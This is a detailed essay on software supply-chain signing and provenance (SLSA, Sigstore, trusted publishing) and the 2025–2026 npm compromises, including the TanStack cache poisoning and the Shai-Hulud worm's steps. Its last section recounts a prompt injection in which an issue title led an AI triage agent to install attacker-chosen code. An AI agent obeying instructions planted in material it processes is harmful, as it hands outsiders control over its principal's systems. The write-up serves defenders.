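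At release time, the job requests another OIDC token, this time with the registry as its audience. The registry checks GitHub's signature and compares the token's claims with Alice's settings. If they match, the job may upload. PyPI, which introduced the scheme, gives the job a temporary upload token. PyPI explains that this token expires by itself, whereas a stolen ordinary token works until its owner notices and revokes it. npm also lets a project refuse all ordinary tokens, according to npm's *Trusted publishers*, and its publishing program creates the provenance automatically.

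With trusted publishing, the registry keeps a list of which workflows may release each package and enforces it at every upload. PGP on PyPI had no equivalent list of keys.

The protection depends on which claims the registry compares. Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, warns registries in a guide not to rely only on the generic issuer, subject and audience claims. One weakness is that names can be reused. If Alice gave up her GitHub username, a stranger could take it, create a repository with the old name and get a token with the same subject. Repositories created after 15 July 2026 have permanent numeric IDs in the subject, which prevents this, but older ones keep the previous format unless their owners opt in, rename them or transfer them.

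Attackers can also exploit a registry that doesn't check which branch a workflow runs from. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* describes attackers who pushed a rogue workflow to a throwaway branch, using the filename the registry trusted. Alice can prevent this by requiring an environment that GitHub restricts to her main branch. GitHub can also require a second person's approval before a job uses that environment.

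### What an attestation contains

npm's provenance uses two formats. in-toto, a framework for signed statements about software production, defines the outer one, the Statement. It has a subject, which identifies one or more files by their hashes, and a predicate, which says something about them. SLSA (pronounced "salsa", for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, defines the predicate for build provenance. The invented statement below follows a real one that DeHamer published in *feat* (2023), a change to npm's code. It abbreviates the hashes and gives plain names where a real statement has full addresses.

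```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "npm: alice-dates 2.4.0",
    "digest": { "sha512": "9c41...e07b" }
  }],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "GitHub Actions workflow v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "workflow": {
          "repository": "alice/dates",
          "path": ".github/workflows/release.yml",
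          "ref": "refs/tags/v2.4.0"
        }
      },
      "internalParameters": {
        "github": { "event_name": "push" }
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [{
        "uri": "alice/dates at v2.4.0",
        "digest": { "gitCommit": "5be2...d19f" }
      }]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "GitHub-hosted runner" },
      "metadata": { "invocationId": "run 88120, attempt 1" }
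    }
  }
}
```

SLSA distinguishes external parameters, which users of the build platform can set, from internal parameters, which the platform itself sets. A verifier must check the external parameters but can skip the internal ones, because it already trusts the platform. The resolved dependencies list what the build fetched, in this case only the source commit. No SLSA level requires this list to be complete, so a package missing from it may still have been fetched.

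A valid signature on this statement is only the start of the check. Anyone with a GitHub account can build a malicious package from their own repository and get a valid attestation for it. Bob therefore has to compare the fields with values he already expects:

| Field | In the example | What Bob compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Signer and builder | GitHub-hosted runner | His list of trusted build platforms |
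| Subject hash | 9c41...e07b | The hash of the file he downloaded |
| Build type | GitHub Actions workflow | The type he expects, which determines what the parameters mean |
| Repository | alice/dates | The library's official repository |
| Workflow and ref | release.yml, tag v2.4.0 | Alice's release workflow and her usual form of tag |

Bob's tool should reject the package if the external parameters include anything he does not recognise. SLSA gives three ways to form expectations. Bob can accept the first version he sees and look for changes later, Alice can declare the right values, or the package name can be the repository's location, as in Go. If the registry both stores Alice's declaration and performs the check, Bob is still trusting the registry. To protect himself from a compromised registry, he has to check the provenance himself against expectations from elsewhere.

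Under SLSA, these comparisons should stop an attacker who can start builds and publish to the registry but cannot write to the source repository. This threat model therefore does not cover a thief with a token that can push code to Alice's repository, or an agent that she has allowed to push there.

### Build Levels 1 to 3

SLSA grades builds by how hard it is to falsify their provenance. The requirements below combine the definitions in SLSA's *Build* with the detailed rules in the full specification. Each level includes the requirements of the one before it.

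| Level | Requirements | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | The producer follows a consistent build process and distributes provenance that identifies the package by its hash and describes how the build produced it. The provenance may be incomplete and unsigned. | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| Build L2 | The build runs on a hosted platform, not on someone's workstation. The platform generates and signs the provenance, and consumers can check that it is authentic. | Tampering after the build |
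| Build L3 | The platform prevents builds from influencing one another, even within one project. The build steps cannot reach the secret that signs the provenance. The platform generates or verifies the provenance fields, and the external parameters are complete. | Tampering during the build |

L0 means a package meets none of these requirements. At L2 the platform needs some control to stop its users from tampering with the provenance, but the specification sets no minimum strength for that control. Even at L3, the build steps may supply the package's hash, but this matters little because whoever controls the build steps also controls the package.

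### Why Level 3 depends on isolation

SLSA describes the attacker's aim using two builds. A build with parameters *P* produces file *X*, and a build with parameters *P′* produces file *Y*. The attacker wants an attestation that *P* produced *Y*. In Alice's case, *P* is her release workflow at tag v2.4.0 and *Y* is a package with a backdoor.

One attack is to interfere with the genuine build. GitHub Actions can cache downloaded packages so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. If an attacker's job can write to a cache that Alice's release job reads, the release job will install the attacker's code, and the provenance will still be accurate about the repository, workflow and commit. Under L3, a build may not alter the memory of another build running at the same time, leave behind anything that affects a later build, or put false entries into another build's cache.

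The other method is to sign a false statement. Keyless signing leaves no stored key to steal, but anyone who obtains the identity token before it expires can create their own key pair and request a certificate from Fulcio. In Alice's workflow, the tests and her dependencies' install scripts run in the same job as the publishing step. That job has permission to request tokens, so any of them could do this. They could not get a certificate for another repository, because GitHub signs the claims and Fulcio copies them into the certificate. But they could sign any file as the product of Alice's workflow, as attackers did with the TanStack packages in May 2026.

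SLSA rates npm's built-in provenance at L2 for this reason. PyPI's *Security Model* recommends a partial remedy: building in one job and publishing from another that only downloads the finished files and uploads them. Few steps can then reach the token, although a poisoned cache could still corrupt the build. To reach L3 on GitHub, developers currently have to call a shared, reusable workflow instead of writing their own. This gives an attacker fewer places to interfere, but users must trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

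L3 does not protect against a malicious administrator of the build platform or make the producer's own instructions safe. An L3 build may still download a script from the internet and run it.

### What the Source Track adds

Build provenance starts from a commit and contains nothing about how that commit got into the repository. Version 1.2 of the specification covers this in a separate Source Track, with levels of its own. SLSA's *Source* defines them as follows:

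- L1 requires a version control system.
- L2 requires a history that nobody can rewrite. For each new revision, the hosting platform issues source provenance, an attestation of when the change happened, who made it and which controls applied.
- L3 requires the platform to enforce the organisation's own rules on protected branches continuously.
- L4 requires two trusted persons to agree to every change to a protected branch, including its final version.

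A trusted person is "a human who is authorized by the organization to propose and approve changes". The two required can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. If Alice's coding agent opens a pull request from its own account, two people must approve it. If the agent uses Alice's account, the platform counts her as the uploader and one colleague's approval is enough, so one fewer person reads the change unless Alice has read it herself.

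The specification has a separate category for automation, the trusted robot, which an organisation may permanently exempt from review. Its examples are Dependabot, which proposes dependency updates, and bots that move code between repositories. A robot qualifies only if nobody acting alone can influence its identity or code. A coding agent could meet that condition, but a stranger's text in an issue might still change what it does, as happened in the 2025 incident that Ganesan describes. The definition does not mention instructions, so it is unclear whether such an agent qualifies.

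The track also relies on the platform's accounts to identify people. Platforms have to document how they identify actors, but SLSA leaves the format of source provenance to them. Someone with a stolen access token can still pass for its owner, and the specification lists a ban on such tokens only as a possible future requirement. A smaller gap is that the list of levels a platform may report in its summary attestation stops at 3, although the track has four.

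### Who has to be honest

With a long-lived PGP key, Bob relies on Alice to guard the key and on whoever told him it was hers. Nobody else takes part when she signs. Keyless signing in a build job adds several parties:

| Party | What it could do if dishonest or compromised | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Issue a token in the name of Alice's workflow to someone else | A logged certificate that matches none of her releases |
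| Fulcio | Issue a certificate without a genuine token | The same |
| Rekor | Change or remove an old entry | Signed roots that outsiders have kept |
| Build platform | Insert a backdoor and issue normal provenance | An independent build from the same source that gives a different file |

The last method works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives the same file. For Alice's release, GitHub hosts the source, issues the token and runs the build, and it also owns npm. An intruder with enough access to GitHub could falsify all of this evidence consistently, and Fulcio and Rekor would still record it.

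Bob also needs authentic copies of Fulcio's root certificate and Rekor's public key. Sigstore's *Security model* says that a rotating group of five keyholders from companies and academic institutions protects both. It also says that Rekor's operator could forge a timestamp much more easily over a short period than over a long one.

Sigstore's logs make misuse visible. A thief with Alice's PGP key can sign a malicious package and send it to one victim, and Alice may never find out. Under Sigstore's rules, Bob's software must reject a certificate that is not in the certificate log, so an attacker has to leave a public record for a signature to pass. But Fulcio does not look for suspicious certificates. Alice, or a service acting for her, has to watch for certificates in her workflow's name, and she will usually find a bad one only after the release.

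She also has to recognise it, and a release that a thief or an agent started through her normal workflow leaves the same kind of entry as her own. One reader of Brockmeier's article objected that a developer who signs in to Sigstore with the GitHub account that pushes the code gains only another point of failure. The objection underrates the public record, but it is right that the signature provides no independent check on that account.

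### What the attestation says about the actor

Alice could push the tag v2.4.0 herself, or her agent could push it from her laptop with her login. Either way, the attestation would name the same repository, workflow and builder, with "push" as the event. If the tag pointed to the same commit and the build were reproducible, the package's hash would also match, and only the run number and times would differ.

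GitHub's token has an "actor" claim, which identifies the account that started the run. However, Sigstore's table of what Fulcio copies into certificates does not list this claim, and DeHamer's npm statement does not contain it either. A definition of GitHub builds maintained by SLSA's community has a place for the account's numeric ID, but only as an optional internal parameter, which verifiers need not check. This fits one of SLSA's guiding principles, "trust code, not individuals", which is meant to let users rely on source code they can inspect instead of on everyone who has upload rights.

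Including the account would distinguish Alice's releases from her agent's only if the agent had its own account, and GitHub's logs of the run have the same limit. If Alice's release environment required a colleague's approval, the registry could at least accept only tokens from jobs that had passed that rule, and GitHub would record an approval from the colleague's account.

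## What supply-chain signing achieved

Provenance does not show Bob whether Alice or her agent started a release. It can still protect him from outsiders if the packages he installs carry it and a program on his side compares it with what he expects. The number of packages with provenance has grown quickly since 2023, but checking it is still rare.

### How many packages carry provenance

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023. RubyGems followed that December, and npm and crates.io, the Rust registry, followed in July 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). PyPI has the longest series of figures. In November 2025, PyPI (2025) reported that trusted publishers uploaded about 10% of its files in February 2024 and over 25% in October 2025. In its review of the whole year, PyPI (2025) counted more than 50,000 projects using trusted publishing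 and found attestations on 17% of uploads.

PGP signatures had covered only 0.3% of files. When PyPI announced support for attestations, its new form of signature, in November 2024, 20 of the 360 top packages had them, according to *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. When *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured the quantity and quality of signatures, most signers still had to manage their own keys. The usual GitHub workflow step for publishing to PyPI now adds attestations by default, which probably explains much of the growth in their use. Attestations are also more likely to be valid than the old signatures, because PyPI checks each one at upload and rejects any that fails. PyPI (2024) linked this rule to its review of the old PGP signatures.

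Estimates of provenance adoption in 2026 vary widely depending on which packages are counted. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sampled packages with at least four releases since April 2024 and found keyless-signed provenance on 51% of the popular npm packages and 26% of the randomly chosen ones. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) looked at the latest version of packages across npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems, and found provenance on only 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry. The two results are compatible because registries hold many packages that nobody has updated for years. Bob's project depends mostly on popular, maintained packages, so the higher figures are more accurate for him.

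### Who checks it

npm shows a checkmark on the web page of a package with provenance. It checks the provenance records when a user runs the command `npm audit signatures`, as Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter by a Node.js maintainer, explains. An ordinary install does not require them. Nobody seems to have measured what share of installs involve a check, and the closest figure comes from pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages. Since November 2025, pnpm has had an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that turn it on. Private repositories would add to that number, but it is still small.

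The setting ranks a trusted publisher above provenance alone, and provenance above nothing. It compares each release with the strongest evidence on any earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro tried to install the latest versions of 1,000 popular packages with it enabled, and 16 failed. Version 6.3.1 of semver, a security fix for an older line, caused 14 of those failures. A maintainer published it by hand in July 2023, after the newer line had begun to carry provenance. pnpm reports it as a "possible package takeover", and 994 of the repositories have had to write an exception for it.

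A malicious release from a hijacked account can look like a legitimate one. On 31 March 2026 an attacker used the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a widely used JavaScript library, to publish two malicious versions. One of them, 0.30.4, was on an older line of the package and had no provenance. The maintainers had published 0.30.3 by hand from the same account, also without provenance. Apart from the version, the two npm records differed only in the account's email address, which the attacker had changed but didn't need to. pnpm's rule refuses both 0.30.3 and 0.30.4, while a looser rule that compares only releases on the same line accepts them.

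The rule also checks only whether evidence exists, so valid provenance from an attacker's own repository can satisfy it. The rule flagged 17 malicious releases in a set of past attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, but the attackers could have got 15 of them past it by adding evidence with the access they already had.

A stricter program could remember a package's full signing identity and raise an alarm when it changes. In a test on 165 packages, this raised at least one alarm for 76% of them, largely because the identity in a Sigstore certificate includes the Git branch or tag, and many projects use a new tag for every release. Comparing only the repository and workflow file cut that to 14%. Santos-Grueiro suggests a compromise in which the program accepts any tag but still detects a change of branch.

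### Attacks that became harder

A stolen publishing token is less useful to an attacker than it used to be. Akeyless' *npm Just Killed the Skeleton Key*, a vendor's article, describes a 2026 attack in which one stolen npm token was used to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in 22 minutes. Trusted publishing leaves no such token to steal, provided the project also refuses ordinary tokens. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, judged trusted publishing "not yet ready for adoption in critical projects", partly because ordinary tokens still worked and because an attacker who took over an account could turn trusted publishing off. npm now lets a project refuse tokens, but the account takeover problem remains.

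The 12 reconstructed attacks between 2018 and 2026, which included 41 malicious releases, give an idea of the benefit. A ban on tokens would have stopped the 20 releases that attackers published with only a stolen token, but none of the 21 they published from a maintainer's account. Many npm users remain exposed to token theft, since tokens that skip two-factor login can still publish packages until January 2027.

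Provenance also makes impostor packages easier to detect. In a dependency confusion attack, someone registers a package that a company's tools mistake for one of its own. The attacker cannot obtain provenance from the company's repository, so SLSA counts dependency confusion as a problem that Build L2 solves. This protection works only if someone checks that the provenance names the expected repository, which pnpm's ranking does not do.

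The effect of signing on unnoticed releases is harder to judge. If a project normally publishes from its build workflow, a release made elsewhere now stands out, as the axios releases did. But most attacked packages had no such record. Santos-Grueiro reviewed npm's malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and found 1,654 attacked packages, of which 17.5% had provenance or a trusted publisher before the attack. Two campaigns account for about half of those, and without them the share is 9.3%. pnpm's rule would have flagged at most 12% of the malicious versions.

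A rule that refuses any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 reconstructed malicious releases, compared with 17 for the evidence rule. Half of the malicious releases were gone within about three hours. Waiting works only because someone else examines new packages in the meantime, but it is becoming the default. Since July 2026, Dependabot has held back each routine update for three days.

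The advisories also include 119 malicious versions that attackers sent through the project's own trusted publisher. pnpm's rule flags none of them, because their evidence is as strong as any earlier release's.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack maintains popular JavaScript libraries for building web applications. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages, all with valid provenance. Tanner Linsley of TanStack wrote an account the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces in full. The attacker had not stolen an npm token or changed the release workflow.

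The attack began the evening before, when the attacker forked (copied on GitHub) one of TanStack's repositories and renamed the fork so that it would be hard to find among the others. The attacker then added a commit containing the malicious code, with "claude" as the author's name and a GitHub no-reply address. Anthropic's Claude was not involved. By 2026 an attacker could presumably expect a commit under that name to attract little attention.

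The next morning the attacker opened a pull request from the fork. GitHub can hold back automated jobs on a newcomer's pull request until a maintainer approves them, and TanStack's tests were held and never approved. But two other workflows used a trigger called `pull_request_target`, which skips the approval and runs with the project's own permissions. The trigger is safe for jobs such as adding labels, but one of these workflows, which measured package sizes, fetched and built the attacker's code.

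Whoever wrote that workflow had seen a danger here and tried to limit the job to read access. However, GitHub saved files to the build cache with a separate token that this limit did not cover, and jobs started by this trigger shared their cache with the main branch. So at 11:29 the attacker's code was able to leave tampered files where the release job would later look for downloaded packages. Two minutes later the attacker reset the pull request so that it appeared to change nothing, closed it and deleted the branch.

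Almost eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix from another contributor, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the tampered cache and ran the attacker's code. Because the workflow used trusted publishing, it had permission to request identity tokens. The malicious code took a token from the memory of the program running the job and published directly to npm.

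The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed. npm received the first malicious versions at 19:20:39, eight seconds before the run ended with the status "failure". Meanwhile, another merge had started a second release run with the same cache. That run delivered a second malicious version of each package at 19:26:14 and failed six seconds later.

Each malicious version collected cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and login keys from the machine that installed it, then republished other packages the victim maintained. According to SLSA, the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the names of Mistral AI and UiPath. It also harmed Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, through TanStack. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intrusion had stayed within the company's GitHub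 environment and had not reached customers' production systems.

TanStack had no alarm of its own and learned of the attack from outsiders. Linsley credits researchers with spotting it within 20 minutes, though in his timeline the first public report came at about 19:50, half an hour after the first batch of malicious versions. TanStack could not withdraw most of the packages itself because npm does not let maintainers remove a package that others depend on, so the malicious versions stayed available until npm's staff acted.

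If Bob had installed one of these versions and made every comparison that build provenance allows, he would have found nothing wrong. The builder, repository, workflow and branch were the expected ones, and the hash matched his file because the attacker had signed that file. The source commit contained only the contributor's harmless fix. One cache entry led to 42 compromised packages because a compromised workflow can publish every package tied to its repository. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that some developers called trusted publishing a double-edged sword for this reason.

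### Level 2 or Level 3

Several reports described the TanStack packages as carrying "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations". The SLSA project correctly disputes this. The signatures were valid, but the level depends on the build platform, which did not provide the isolation that L3 requires. One build affected a later one by putting false entries into a cache they shared, and the build steps could access the identity that signs the provenance. npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2.

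The error is easy to make because an npm attestation uses SLSA's provenance format whatever the level, and no field in it gives the level. Verifiers have to find out which level the builder named in the attestation has achieved.

The TanStack attack exposed a gap in L2 and is not evidence that L3 fails. TanStack's own account shows that the attacker got in through the cache. The specification's L3 rule against cache poisoning predates the attack, so the standards project did not add it afterward to explain the failure.

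L3 would not have been a complete solution either. The specification does not cover unsafe triggers such as the one TanStack used, which can also expose credentials unrelated to the build. npm also accepts packages with L2 provenance or none. If the release job had still been able to request a publishing token while running the attacker's code, the malware could have reached npm without L3 provenance, and only users who required L3 would have rejected it.

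### The Red Hat packages

Three weeks later, on 1 June 2026, malicious versions of Red Hat's npm packages appeared, again with valid provenance. The cause was simpler. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), malware in an extension for the editor VS Code had compromised a GitHub account, and on 29 May the attacker began using it to push unauthorised commits. The security company Wiz, cited in Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave*, identified the account as an employee's and found that the commits had bypassed code review. They were orphan commits, with no connection to the repositories' earlier history.

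The attacker used this access to add malicious workflows, and Red Hat's genuine pipeline ran them. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks internet attacks, counts at least 32 affected packages and roughly 90 versions, with about 80,000 downloads a week in total. The practical harm was probably limited, because the packages are components of Red Hat's web console, the company released no new version of the console in that period, and it found no product built with the affected versions. Red Hat closed the incident on 17 June.

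TanStack's provenance pointed to a clean commit, but the malware came from somewhere else. Red Hat's provenance accurately identified the attacker's commits as the source, and an isolated builder would have built the same malware from them.

### What could have stopped the two attacks

The table gives my estimate of how well each proposed measure would have worked, assuming it was in force and users or the registry acted on it.

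| Measure | TanStack | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated builds | Yes, if the publishing permission was isolated too | No |
| Required review of every source change | No | Yes |
| Human approval of each release on npm | Probably | Probably |
| Independent rebuilding | Yes, for packages that rebuild reliably | No |
| Alert on releases from failed runs | Partly | No sign that the runs failed |
| Waiting a day before installing | Yes | Probably |

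GitHub has closed much of the route attackers used to get into TanStack. Its overview of measures against such attacks lists two changes. Since June 2026, jobs with untrusted triggers can read the shared cache but not write to it, and GitHub's standard step for fetching code won't fetch a stranger's code under the commonly exploited triggers unless the project opts out. These changes should help other projects too. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) traced five compromises to `pull_request_target` and a similar trigger, which were tied for the most common root cause. TanStack stopped using `pull_request_target` and turned off its caches, according to heise's *After cyberattacks*.

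Requiring SLSA's source provenance as well as build provenance would have caught Red Hat's attacker, because someone with one employee's account would still have had to get a change past review. Source rules would not have protected TanStack's users, because the commit in the provenance was a normal one that a maintainer had merged. A consumer therefore needs rules about both source and build, but pnpm's check, the only one whose use anyone has counted, covers neither.

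Linsley complained that trusted publishing has "no per-publish review", so any code in the workflow can publish once the link exists. npm had no such review when the attack happened, but later that month it released staged publishing, which holds an upload until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. Since September a maintainer can approve only after malware scanning has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). With staged publishing, the token from TanStack's workflow would have left 84 releases in a queue, half of them duplicates of packages just submitted, and somebody would surely have questioned them. Staged publishing is optional, though, and an attacker who tampered with one expected release would have a better chance, because the maintainer would be waiting for it.

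### Independent rebuilding

A rebuilder is a third party that rebuilds a package from source on its own machines, and either compares the result with the published file or offers its own version for download. It does not share the original project's cache, so it would have produced clean TanStack packages. Comparing them with the published files would also have exposed the attack, since the published files contained a large script that the source did not.

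This relies on honest packages matching when rebuilt, and many do not. Solarin and colleagues distinguish reproducible builds from verifiable packages, whose source, tools and build instructions an outsider can also identify. They wrote a program that takes a published package, looks for its source commit and build tools in public records, rebuilds it with the registry's standard commands and compares the two versions. It counts a match if the files are identical, if they differ only in details such as timestamps, or if any other differences are in metadata it treats as harmless.

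The program was run on 34,005 packages from the four registries. It rebuilt 51% of the npm packages without provenance, and 53% of those rebuilds matched, so it verified about 27% overall. It rebuilt 72% of the npm packages with provenance, and 73% of those matched, or about 53% overall. In a direct comparison on 600 packages, the program verified 331, while Google's OSS Rebuild, which already verifies popular packages this way, verified 158.

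Packages with provenance do better mostly because of the habits of the projects that adopt it. When the researchers rebuilt the same packages without using the attestations, the share they verified fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, and on RubyGems it rose slightly. Most of the differences they traced came from changed versions of build tools, or from workflows that generated extra files or edited the source before publishing. Provenance can also point to the wrong commit, because some workflows start from one commit, update the version number, commit again and publish the result, while the attestation records only the commit that triggered the run.

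So a mismatch alone is weak evidence of an attack. More than a quarter of the completed rebuilds of npm packages with provenance failed to match, and hardly any of those packages can have been under attack. A more useful warning sign would be a package that stops matching after several matching releases in a row, though I know of no figures on how often that happens innocently. Deciding which differences to ignore as harmless also needs care. The TanStack malware started from one extra dependency entry in the package's metadata, and Solarin and colleagues warn that some of the differences they ignore may affect security.

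Rebuilding would not have helped against Red Hat's attacker, because a rebuilder that starts from the commit in the provenance and follows its workflow produces the malware again.

### Alerts on failed runs

Both TanStack release runs failed, yet packages appeared on npm under their identity. Standard tools for checking provenance do not check whether the run succeeded. They could, because the attestation includes the run's identifier and anyone can look up a public run on GitHub. SLSA estimates that an alert on packages attributed to failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes.

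An alert could not have prevented the first batch, because the status "failure" existed only from 19:20:47, after that batch was already on npm. It could have come five minutes before the second batch and nearly half an hour before the first public report. GitHub owns npm and runs the build service, so it could also hold each package back until its run has finished successfully, which would have stopped both batches.

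The signal existed only because the malware happened to break TanStack's tests. Linsley lists this among his team's strokes of luck and notes that a more careful attacker could have published undetected for hours longer.

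## Compromised accounts

A compromised account keeps its holder's name, keys and history while someone else uses it, so checking only those doesn't reveal the compromise. Other evidence may still reveal it, and how much of that evidence exists depends on what the attacker controls.

| What the attacker controls | Example | What is genuine | What is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A login obtained by phishing | Popular npm packages, September 2025 | The account | The person and the computer |
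| A stolen token | The Shai-Hulud worm, from September 2025 | The token | The person and the program using it |
| The holder's computer | axios, March 2026 | The account and the computer | The person and the program |
| Text that the holder's agent reads | Cline, February 2026 | The account, the computer, the agent and its principal | The instruction |

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. An attacker can control a build pipeline without taking over any maintainer's account, as happened at TanStack.

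The 2024 backdoor in the xz compression library does not belong in the table because nobody stole the account used to add it. The contributor earned trust with more than two years of useful work and then abused it.

### Phished logins

Josh Junon helps maintain some of the most widely used packages on npm. In September 2025 he received an email from an address at npmjs.help, a domain registered two days earlier. The email told him to update his two-factor login before 10 September and linked to a copy of npm's login page. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the page asked for his username, password and one-time code, and that the attackers probably relayed them to the real site. They would have had to do this quickly, because such a code usually lasts about half a minute.

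According to Krebs on Security (2025), the attackers then changed the email address on Junon's account, which locked him out for a time, and added malicious code to at least 18 packages with more than two billion combined weekly downloads. npm had received the correct password and login code, and the new releases appeared under Junon's account.

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, the company that spotted the attack, told Krebs that popular packages should require proof that code was submitted by the owner, "not just by that person's account". He proposed provenance as the remedy. It would have exposed these releases, because the attackers never touched Junon's GitHub account and uploaded from somewhere unexpected. But provenance identifies a workflow, so it would not have proved that the owner submitted the code.

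Passkeys protect against phishing more directly. A passkey is a key pair that a phone, computer or hardware key creates for one website. At login, the website sends a random challenge, and the device signs it together with data that identifies the site the browser is showing. Junon's device would have had no passkey for npmjs.help, and npm would have rejected a signature made for that address. Passkeys therefore protect users even when they believe a fake site is real, whereas a one-time code works for whoever enters it first.

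*A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* attributes five of its 18 entries to phishing. It advises maintainers to use passkeys on every account that could be used to reset another, including email, the password manager and the domain registrar. At the time, GitHub also required a second login method that phishers could exploit, so the survey suggests setting up one-time codes and then deleting the secret that generates them.

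### Stolen tokens

A passkey protects the login, but a token created after the login works without the passkey. The Shai-Hulud worm, which GitHub learned of on 14 September 2025, used such tokens to spread. When a developer installed an infected package, its install script searched the computer for secrets and used any npm token it found to infect the developer's own packages. GitHub removed more than 500 packages to stop the worm.

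Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, took apart a later version, which spread in April 2026 through a false release of the password manager Bitwarden's command-line program. It worked in four steps:

1. It asked npm whether the stolen token could publish packages and skip two-factor login.
2. It listed every package that the token could change.
3. It downloaded the latest version of each, added itself as an install script and raised the last part of the version number.
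4. It published the result with the stolen token.

No person takes part in any of these steps, so requiring someone to touch a hardware key for each release would stop the worm. Shorter token lifetimes help less, because a worm needs only minutes and GitHub's plan after Shai-Hulud still let publishing tokens last up to seven days. That limit mainly protects against tokens that leaked long ago or that their owners forgot to revoke.

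Revoking a stolen token can cause malware on the victim's computer to do more damage. The malware that spread from TanStack in May 2026 installed a background service that tried the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds. If GitHub rejected the token as invalid, the service deleted the user's home directory. It shut itself down after 24 hours. A victim therefore has to disconnect the computer first, revoke the token from another machine, and remove the service before reconnecting. The thief can keep using the token until the victim revokes it. Even after that, releases that are already out stay available until the registry withdraws them.

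### Malware on the holder's computer

The axios attack began about two weeks before the malicious releases. Solar Designer (2026), in *Re*, forwarded an account of it by the lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, to a security mailing list. Someone posing as the founder of a real company invited Saayman to a Slack workspace with the company's branding, apparent staff and several other open-source maintainers. During a video meeting that followed, a message said that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which was a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider operate the computer.

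VentureBeat (2026) reports that the attacker published with a long-lived npm token, while Saayman mentions only "npm account credentials". The difference matters less here than in the other cases, because an attacker who controls the maintainer's computer can use almost anything the maintainer can. VentureBeat also reports that npm had by then made phishing-resistant login mandatory. This protects against fake websites, but not against a program on a computer where the maintainer has already logged in.

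Users could have noticed one of the two bad releases by how it was published. Datadog Security Labs (2026) found that the previous version on the newer line, 1.14.0, had come through trusted publishing, while the attacker uploaded 1.14.1 directly from the account. The bad release on the older line had no such warning sign.

The attacker published 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. At about 01:00 outsiders began to report the problem on the project's issue page, and the attacker used Saayman's account to delete their reports. At 01:38 another collaborator pointed out the deletions in public and contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first one appeared. Anyone who waits a day before installing new releases would have avoided the malicious versions.

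The collaborator could act because his account was separate from the stolen one. Similarly, an email alert about each new release is of little use if it goes only to the maintainer whose computer the attacker controls, since the attacker can delete it. If npm had required a second person to approve the release, the attacker would have had to deceive two people.

### An agent steered by what it reads

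Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installs. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers set up another agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort new issues in their GitHub repository. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by opening an issue (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*). The workflow copied the issue's title directly into the agent's instructions, and the agent could run any command.

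Khan tested this on a copy of the repository. His issue title told the agent to install a helper tool before doing anything else, and Claude installed it in every attempt. The tool's install script could then run whatever code he chose. The issue title was a prompt injection, an instruction placed in material that an agent was only meant to process. Prompt injection works because a language model receives its principal's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates them.

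The sorting job had no publishing tokens, but it could write tampered files to the build cache, much as the attacker's job did at TanStack three months later. The nightly release job would load those files and expose its tokens, which could also publish Cline's ordinary releases. Khan reported this on 1 January 2026, wrote several more times without a useful reply, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline's maintainers merged a fix about half an hour later, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026).

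Cline's team then deleted the wrong npm token while trying to revoke the old one. On 11 February they assured Khan that every old token was invalid, although an anonymous person had just told him otherwise. On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change from the previous version was an added script that installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on the user's computer. The release was available for eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Testing the old token after the deletion would have revealed the mistake. A seven-day limit on token lifetimes would also have prevented the release, because any token that existed on 9 February would have expired by the 16th.

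The thief probably got in through an issue title. The blog that LWN quotes presents this as fact, while Khan writes only "presumably". He found that nightly release jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of his own published cache-tampering tool. On 31 January, an account named "glthub-actions", with an "l" in place of the first "i", had opened and closed a series of test issues. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, Cline moved its npm releases to trusted publishing after the incident.

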